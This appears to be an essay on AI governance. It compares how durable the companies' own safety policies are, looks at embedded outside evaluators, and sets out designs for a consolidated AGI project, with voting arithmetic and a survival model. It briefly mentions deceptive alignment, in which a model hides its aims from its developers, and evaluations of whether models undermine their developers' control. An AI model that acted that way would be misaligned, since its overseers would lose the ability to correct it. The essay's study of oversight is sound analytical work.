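Three cases can't establish that this was the decisive difference. They are well known partly because of how they turned out, and historians might never have studied a less prominent programme with the Navy's structure and a poor record. The risks also differed greatly. NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights, but launching people into orbit and bringing them back is harder than running a reactor of a familiar type, so even an excellent organisation might have lost one. Rickover's personality may have mattered as much as any rule, although the programme kept its record for more than twenty years after he left.

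Accident counts can even be misleading. The worst accident at an American commercial nuclear plant happened four years after Congress created a separate regulator, but the AEC had approved the reactor's construction. These cases show that an organisation can put itself under severe schedule pressure without a domestic rival. They cannot show whether competition would have made matters worse, because there was no second American shuttle programme or private submarine fleet to compare them with.

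## AI companies' own safety rules, 2023 to 2026

The safety rules AI companies have written for themselves are the closest evidence on how long a consolidated AI project's internal rules would last, since nobody has yet built such a project. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since rewritten theirs.

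A major limit of this comparison is that these companies compete with each other, while a consolidated project would have no domestic competitor. A promise that a company dropped to keep up with rivals might have survived inside a single project. In both cases, though, the organisation that a rule restrains could also rewrite it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required the company to strengthen its safeguards, in steps called AI Safety Levels, as its models became capable of more dangerous things. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

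Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the company's earlier commitment to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", and blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its own, milder announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that two years of using the policy had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent.

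The new text does add transparency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update so far. California's legislators made a similar trade when they followed SB 1047 with SB 53.

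Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. In its defence, the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might relax its safeguards if a rival reached dangerous capabilities without similar ones. But many readers had taken the policy as a promise to stop regardless of what rivals did, and the employee who led the rewrite accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

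Anthropic seems to have followed its own procedure, but its promise to pause still failed when it was most needed. Such a promise is easy to keep while safeguards are keeping up and competitors are far behind. By 2026, keeping it might have meant falling behind competitors, which was the reason Anthropic gave for dropping it.

SB 53 may also have contributed, since from January 2026 California could fine a large developer for breaking its published framework. It can't be the whole explanation, because people inside Anthropic had begun pushing for a rewrite about a year earlier, before SB 53 passed.

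### When a rival lowers its standards

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, regardless of what other developers did. The April 2025 version added that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements."

OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, then announce the adjustment. It would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

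There is a sensible argument for this clause. Suppose a competitor's model will already explain how to break into a hospital's network. If OpenAI's model refuses, an attacker will use the competitor's, and OpenAI's customers will put up with refusals that prevent very little harm.

This reasoning allows the race to cut safety that Askell and colleagues describe. If one developer halves its safeguards, OpenAI can cut its own nearly as much and still be the more careful of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line of the new framework for criticism. The conditions would slow these cuts, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

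Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had similarly said in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. By the spring of 2025, all three companies had told the public that they might weaken their safety rules if a competitor's were weaker. This part of the record applies least well to a single project, unless its leaders treated a foreign programme as a rival.

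### Google DeepMind's additions

DeepMind has mostly expanded its framework, which uses "critical capability levels" to mark the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research done by machines (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). In February 2025, Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). Version 3.0 added more kinds of risk in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called it the company's most comprehensive approach yet and said the company keeps the framework up to date because AI is advancing.

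The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is dated 17 April 2026. It merges the sections on misalignment and automated AI research, which were previously separate, tightens a security standard, and adds a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the update an improvement overall but finds the governance section thin and the framework still reliant on the company's internal judgement.

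A voluntary policy can get stronger over several revisions, even at a company facing heavy competition. But adding risks to a list is easier than stopping a training run, and DeepMind's additions have not been tested the way Anthropic's pause commitment was when it failed.

### Who can rewrite the rules, and who finds out

No outsider has to agree to any of these changes. Under the Anthropic policy in force before February, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. DeepMind and its parent company, Google, decide on changes to DeepMind's framework.

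The boards are a check on chief executives, who have to persuade the directors. But directors are responsible for the company's survival as well as its safety. Once they believe that a slower company would lose its influence over how the industry behaves, both responsibilities become reasons not to slow down.

The companies also differ in how openly they announce changes. Anthropic published its new policy with an explanation and a list of past versions, and told a reporter what it had given up. OpenAI described its rival clause in a public post. Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework is the only version the company released without a press release. DeepMind added "Updated April 17, 2026" to its September post and put the new version on its list. People already following the framework would have noticed the change, but few others would.

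State law now covers some of this by requiring large developers in California to publish a changed framework with their reasons for the change. OpenAI has written a separate document for its legal duties in California and the EU. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to models used internally that might get around human oversight. Promises that appear only in OpenAI's voluntary framework may be harder for California to enforce.

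Vague wording makes even public changes to safety rules hard to judge. Most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. A company with such a policy can change its behaviour a lot without changing the text.

### What caution has cost

Internal rules have sometimes imposed burdens on these companies. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and filters because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy then in force required these protections, and Anthropic applied them before it had proof that the model was dangerous.

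In the largest recent case, Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, will start in January instead of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

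The delay came nine months after Anthropic deleted its promise to pause. The company's leaders decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security, found that they didn't yet meet it and waited, though no clause like the old one forced them to. That reflects well on the people in charge in November 2026, but it is poor evidence that a written rule can hold, because the same people could have lowered the standard or ended the delay early. Amodei also wrote that if he and his colleagues stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop". Stopping now depends on what the company's leaders believe, rather than on the comparison between capabilities and safeguards that the 2023 policy used.

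Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports a model estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than six weeks mainly because research continued during the delay, and Anthropic can use what its researchers learned when the run starts.

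Lifland thinks more highly of another Anthropic experiment, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the forecasting model predicts that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The wait has a larger effect because it would apply again with every new model. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislation to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain, and they measure only delay. Six weeks of work on protecting a model's weights from theft could be valuable even if it barely slowed the technology.

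Outsiders can't easily check whether the delay was a sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported it on 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared. Training was to have begun that month. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and was moving to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a sham. That is plausible, and it means publicity helps hold the company to its word.

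Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and noted that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A company can therefore follow a strict rule on releases while its own staff use a dangerous model every day.

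### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same on 12 September. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models remotely or read what the companies chose to show them.

Anthropic and OpenAI then bargained over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". By October both companies had asked for significant control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a competitor. One idea was to have company staff watch the evaluators as they worked.

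Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Among the press reports, Сизов (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, for a Ukrainian news site. A month later, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

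| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, about the same as Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected safety tests | Training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months |
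| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto a report | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models | Public reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Right to discuss the limits | METR can say whether a redaction was justified | Transluce can say whether the limits affected its conclusions | Apollo can explain the conditions of its work |

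OpenAI's version is the weaker one. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, given what Axios reported about those models. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but the public won't see them.

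METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first results from the company, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The objection is reasonable and the problem is hard to avoid, because how quickly Anthropic can improve its models is both a trade secret and the danger METR was trying to measure.

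METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a far broader power than the redaction categories announced in October would suggest. The assessment may have run under a separate agreement, but if it didn't, those categories allow more redaction than their wording implies.

METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic, which had published a risk report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen the private data, and without its review the public would have had only Anthropic's interpretation.

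### Who can send the evaluators home

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that the two have close social ties. Anthropic later announced terms that give METR more freedom to publish than he might have expected, but they don't resolve his objection about revocation.

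Throwing METR out would embarrass a company, which offers some protection as long as METR is willing to speak up, but it might hesitate. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on good relations with companies and that this had shaped an earlier pilot. Among other things, it had offered participants a "silent exit option", which lets a company leave without most of the embarrassment.

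Funding is another weak point. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and workspace.

OpenAI's pilots expire without anyone having to end them. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, and OpenAI decides on every request for more access. Apollo Research's pilot, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), was meant to test whether models try to undermine their developers' control. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the work, perhaps too much to answer that question (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo could say so because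 it had insisted on the right to describe the limits on its work.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of company pledges that includes working with outside evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Altman had made that promise nine weeks earlier, and OpenAI may still keep it in 2027. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, which would prevent companies, including his own, from deciding to remove them.

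## Public rules and a single project's internal rules compared

Researchers have designed several consolidated AI projects. Most aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do essentially all the economically useful work people do. The designers describe membership, security and money in detail, but say much less about who could later relax a project's safety rules.

### Who could change the rules

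*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train advanced models. Its member countries would make cloud companies block anyone else's training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones, expand only after proving them safe, and stop if it couldn't.

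No state law is that strict. But the proposal has no voting rule, and it doesn't specify who would decide what counts as proof or who could relax the requirement. *Taking control* (2023), which adopts the plan, promises "democratic oversight".

Other plans are named after CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but differ widely. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wants a coalition of companies and countries to agree on a plan for safely scaling AI (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*). *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) describes a European institution that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. Its managers and a board of independent experts would write a safety framework, and the experts would audit whether the managers followed it. Representatives of the member countries would have the final say, with no formal outside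 oversight. Major decisions, presumably including later changes to the framework, would need a weighted supermajority.

The European plan also has "predefined triggers", which would add checks once models reached certain capabilities. These would help if they stayed in place. Anthropic's promise to pause was the same kind of trigger, and the company removed it.

CERN writes its own safety rules and cooperates with France and Switzerland under treaties, according to the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025). An AI project that copied CERN closely would also have internal safety rules. Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that CERN's research has few military uses, so its members have less to fear from one another than the members of an AI project would.

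Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, is a better guide to how voting rules change over time. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the history. In 1964 the United States had about 60 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of allies holding 12.5 percent. On some subjects, this requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

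Intelsat's 1964 deal required the members to renegotiate, and in 1973 they capped the American share at 40 percent. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later ended Intelsat's near-monopoly, and it became a private company in 2001.

### A draft treaty and its arithmetic

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model into a draft treaty, which it presents as work in progress. The United States would hold 52 percent of the project and eight other founding countries would share 15 percent. Later investors could buy 23 percent, and the last 10 percent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models on their own. Adopting the project's safety policy, deploying a model or amending the treaty would require a two-thirds vote. The United States could decide most other matters alone.

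The two-thirds rule might protect the allies less than it seems to. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, and could rewrite the safety policy by itself. The plan's summary prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding countries, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits that condition. Governments would probably notice the gap before signing, but the allies' influence over safety could depend on that clause.

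The plan also has physical protections. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, decrypting a model's weights would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. An ally that lost a vote could therefore still resist the decision.

The treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement. Members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. They might therefore be renegotiating the safety rules just when the technology was most dangerous and control over it most valuable.

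Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. He expects the US government to make the decisions, while allies could object or leave but would have no formal vote. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a global project that the signatory countries could keep restricting as needed, but warns that the project might become powerful compared with any one of them.

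All of these are still proposals. The EU has announced a smaller scheme called RAISE to support AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations, which published the European blueprint, thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the EU designs it well.

### Veto players, speed and secrecy

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a rule can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policies are harder to change when there are more veto players and their preferences are further apart. Two bodies that always want the same thing count as one veto player.

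Repealing California's frontier law normally requires the agreement of three veto players (both houses of the legislature and the governor). Repealing the California, New York and Illinois laws separately would require the agreement of nine. But a federal statute could override all three laws with the agreement of only the House, the Senate and the President, so in practice the laws' safety is limited by how hard it is to pass one. An attorney general can also leave a law unenforced without anyone else's agreement.

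A national project could have a single veto player. If the President appoints the director and can dismiss them, requiring the director's signature as well as the President's adds little protection. A treaty project's rules could be harder to weaken than the state laws. According to the summary of Forethought's plan, weakening the safety policy would require the agreement of the United States and at least five other founders. But Belfield notes that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence, so they might agree to weaken a safety rule to protect something they care about more.

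The table compares three arrangements. Its last column assumes that the treaty includes the condition about founding countries.

| | State laws for competing companies | National project | Treaty project on Forethought's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must agree to weaken a rule | Two houses and a governor in each state, or the House, Senate and President for all of them | Perhaps only the director or the President | The United States and at least five other founders |
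| How fast it could happen | Usually months | Possibly a day | As soon as the governments agree, since the draft has no waiting period |
| Who would know | Anyone who follows legislation, though enforcement is harder to see | Staff with security clearance and any officials who oversee them | Member governments, and the public if they choose to publish it |
| Who would gain | Developers, their investors and politicians who want faster progress | Managers with deadlines, contractors and a President who wants a lead | The same groups, plus members eager for early access |
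| What would remain | Other states' laws, EU rules and negligence suits | Very little, unless a statute or an outside regulator also binds the project | Kill switches, encrypted weights and members' own laws |

More veto players don't make a rule better. If the founders began with a weak safety policy, a few reluctant governments could stop the others from improving it.

### The case for a single project

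Safer designs carry an alignment tax, which Hausenloy and colleagues call a "safety tax". A project with no domestic rival could accept it without losing customers. The project could also adopt rules that no state has passed, such as MAGIC's requirement to stop when it can't prove a model safe. Forethought's 2026 plan suggests that the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

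A single project would also remove the usual reason for lobbying against safety rules. If private developers no longer built frontier models, they would have no frontier releases to protect.

But the project's monopoly would also depend on public rules. Member countries would have to ban everyone else's large training runs and keep the ban in force for years. The excluded companies would have far more to gain from repealing it than they had from weakening SB 1047. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside whether such a ban is politically feasible. A project could therefore lose its advantage in the same legislatures where the state frontier laws are at risk.

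Most of the designs would also keep companies involved. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, since buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. The partnership he proposes would let them profit, and under Forethought's 2026 plan the project would hire one or more of them to do the development. Contractors would still have reason to lobby for faster schedules and easier tests, but they would lobby the project's board, and the public would see less of it. Governments can lobby too, and Petropoulos and colleagues warn that member countries might steer funding towards their own industries.

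Ownership of AI companies has also become a political question. In October, Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had argued against government control in June. Public ownership would remove shareholders' pressure for profit, but it wouldn't settle who could change the safety rules.

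### The case against

A single project would put the people who write the safety rules, the people who build the models and often the government paying for them under one authority. A similar arrangement worked badly at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a project's checks and balances would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. There would also be fewer outsiders with the technical skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The paper concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that centralising would probably be harmful overall because it concentrates power.

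The 2024 analysis also gives reasons to doubt that one project would reduce racing much. Teams inside it might compete with each other, while regulation could slow a race between private companies. Rival companies also sometimes examine each other's models or publish safety research to look more responsible, and a monopoly would lose that. This last point is reasonable but limited, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written policies that let a competitor's weaker standards affect their own. Competition probably protects people better against one organisation abusing its power than against several organisations all cutting safety.

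Secrecy would make a broken rule harder to discover. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for revealing classified information. An engineer who learns that her team has skipped a test may not know whether another team ran it, and she can't safely ask anyone outside. Secrecy would help protect the weights from theft, which matters because a thief could remove every safeguard. But Belfield points out that secrecy contributed to false Cold War alarms about a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. A similar false alarm about China could persuade a project's leaders to drop a safety rule, and few people would be able to correct them. Belfield suggests strong whistleblower protection and oversight by Congress and the courts.

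Foreign rivalry could restore much of the pressure that a domestic monopoly removes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The paper argues that such a race could push competitors to keep lowering their safety standards, and that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

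In a 2024 analysis, Forethought found the effect on that rivalry unclear. Pooling Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause. But China might centralise too, and a president who had sold the project as a way to beat China would find a pause hard to defend. The project's founding purpose therefore matters a great deal. MAGIC would have a mandate to build AI as safely as possible, whereas the commission's programme would be set up to win the rivalry.

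A federal project could also escape the existing state laws. States generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations without permission from Congress. Even if they could, the main duties in California's law depend on a developer's revenue, and a government project might have none.

### A simple survival model

A small calculation with invented inputs shows how durable a project's internal rule would have to be. Suppose each of three state laws has a 15 percent chance of being gutted each year, independently of the others, and Congress has a 10 percent chance each year of passing a statute that cancels all three.

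One state law lasts five years with probability 0.85^5, or about 44 percent. The chance that all three fail is (1 − 0.85^5)^3, or about 17 percent, so at least one lasts with a probability of about 83 percent. But Congress must also leave them alone for five years, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. Together:

0.9^5 × (1 − (1 − 0.85^5)^3) ≈ 49 percent

If a single project's rule has a probability p of failing each year, it lasts five years with probability (1 − p)^5. This probability is above 49 percent only if p is below about 13 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

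| Assumption changed | Chance that at least one public rule lasts five years | Yearly risk at which a project's rule does equally well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 13% |
| Congress never cancels state laws | 83% | 4% |
| Yearly risk from Congress is 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Yearly risk to each state law is 5% | 58% | 10% |
| Yearly risk to each state law is 30% | 25% | 24% |
| Six states have laws instead of three | 57% | 11% |
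| The three state laws always fall together | 26% | 23.5% |
| Half of federal statutes bring in an equally strong rule that lasts | 69% | 7% |

Even a hundred state laws could not raise the chance above 59 percent, because a single act of Congress would cancel them all. Companies that want to remove state rules therefore have good reason to focus on Congress. The last row shows why it matters whether Congress replaces them.

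There is little evidence on the yearly risk that a project's internal rules would fail to last. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two and a half years, and OpenAI's unconditional limit on risk lasted sixteen months. Those records suggest a yearly risk well above 13 percent, but both companies had competitors. The Navy's reactor arrangements have lasted since 1982. At 13 percent a year, the odds of lasting that long would be only about 1 in 500, but a statute has also backed the arrangements since 1984.

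### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is the strength of the rule. It counts a state law as a success even if only the weakest of the three laws survives. Only Illinois requires outside audits, and its law has just a 26 percent chance of lasting five years.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state law would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 5 percent if it survived, and that a project's rule would cut it by 40 percent if it lasted. The project's rule would reduce the risk more on average even if it had only a 10 percent chance of lasting and the law had a 49 percent chance of surviving. The expected reduction would be 4 percent for the rule and about 2.5 percent for the law.

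The model also leaves out the number of developers a rule has to restrain. If five companies each have a 2 percent yearly chance of a disastrous mistake, the chance that at least one makes such a mistake in a given year is almost 10 percent. A single project with a 5 percent yearly chance would be less careful than any of the five, but the total risk would be lower. This is one of the better arguments for consolidation, though it fails if the project prompts other countries to start their own.

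The model leaves out some facts that favour public rules. A legislature can restore a law it has weakened, but in the model every loss is permanent. The model also omits the EU, whose rules Congress can't cancel. If the EU's rules had an independent 10 percent risk of being lost each year, the chance that at least one public rule would last five years would rise from 49 to 79 percent. However, the EU's rules might not apply to an AI model that a company never sells there.

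Other omissions in the model count against public rules. The same political mood could weaken several state laws and persuade Congress to act, which would make the laws less independent than the model assumes. The model also counts a law as surviving even if nobody enforces it, and a project's rule as surviving even if managers keep waiving it.

### Combining a project with outside rules

Governments could build a project and also bind it with public law. A charter passed by Congress would stop a president from rewriting the safety rules unilaterally. A treaty would also involve other governments, though it might be easier to leave than to amend, since American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress. The kill switches in Forethought's 2026 plan are partly a defence against an attempted takeover of the project by the American government.

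Belfield combines three layers. National regulators might eventually have to approve large training runs, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check the regulators' work. The agency could also oversee the American-led project and the organisations licensed to use its models. Countries without a certified system of regulation couldn't import the most advanced chips. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a similar combination, in which the agency would supervise how the project shared its models. The threat to withhold chips would work best against countries that don't make them. It would be weaker against the United States, which designs many of them, although companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands, both American allies, control essential steps in their production.

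In the European blueprint, the institution's safety framework would follow the EU's code of practice, so its members wouldn't have to write one from scratch. But the European Commission enforces the AI Act, and the EU would be one of the institution's main funders. The Commission might also hold a tie-breaking seat on the board, so it could have to judge a safety decision that it had cast the deciding vote for.

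Forethought's 2024 analysis suggests limiting the project to safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. The project would then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Those companies would know enough to notice problems and would have no reason to stay quiet about them, unless they depended too heavily on the project's goodwill. Another option is to keep several developers but require each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) also favours several partly independent centres of control that watch one another.

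How much an outside regulator adds depends on its independence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 25 percent chance each year that a project's leaders try to gut a safety rule. A regulator that blocks 60 percent of these attempts cuts the yearly risk to 10 percent, below the 13 percent needed to match the three state laws. If the President can dismiss the regulator's members and it blocks only 20 percent, the risk is 20 percent and the project's rule does worse than the state laws. The regulator would also need its own budget and test results.

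An international regulator would need the consent of the countries where the most powerful models are built. *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reported that twenty countries and the EU asked the United Nations in September 2026 for an AI watchdog with the power to verify compliance. The United States and China were not among them, and OpenAI was promoting an American-led alternative.
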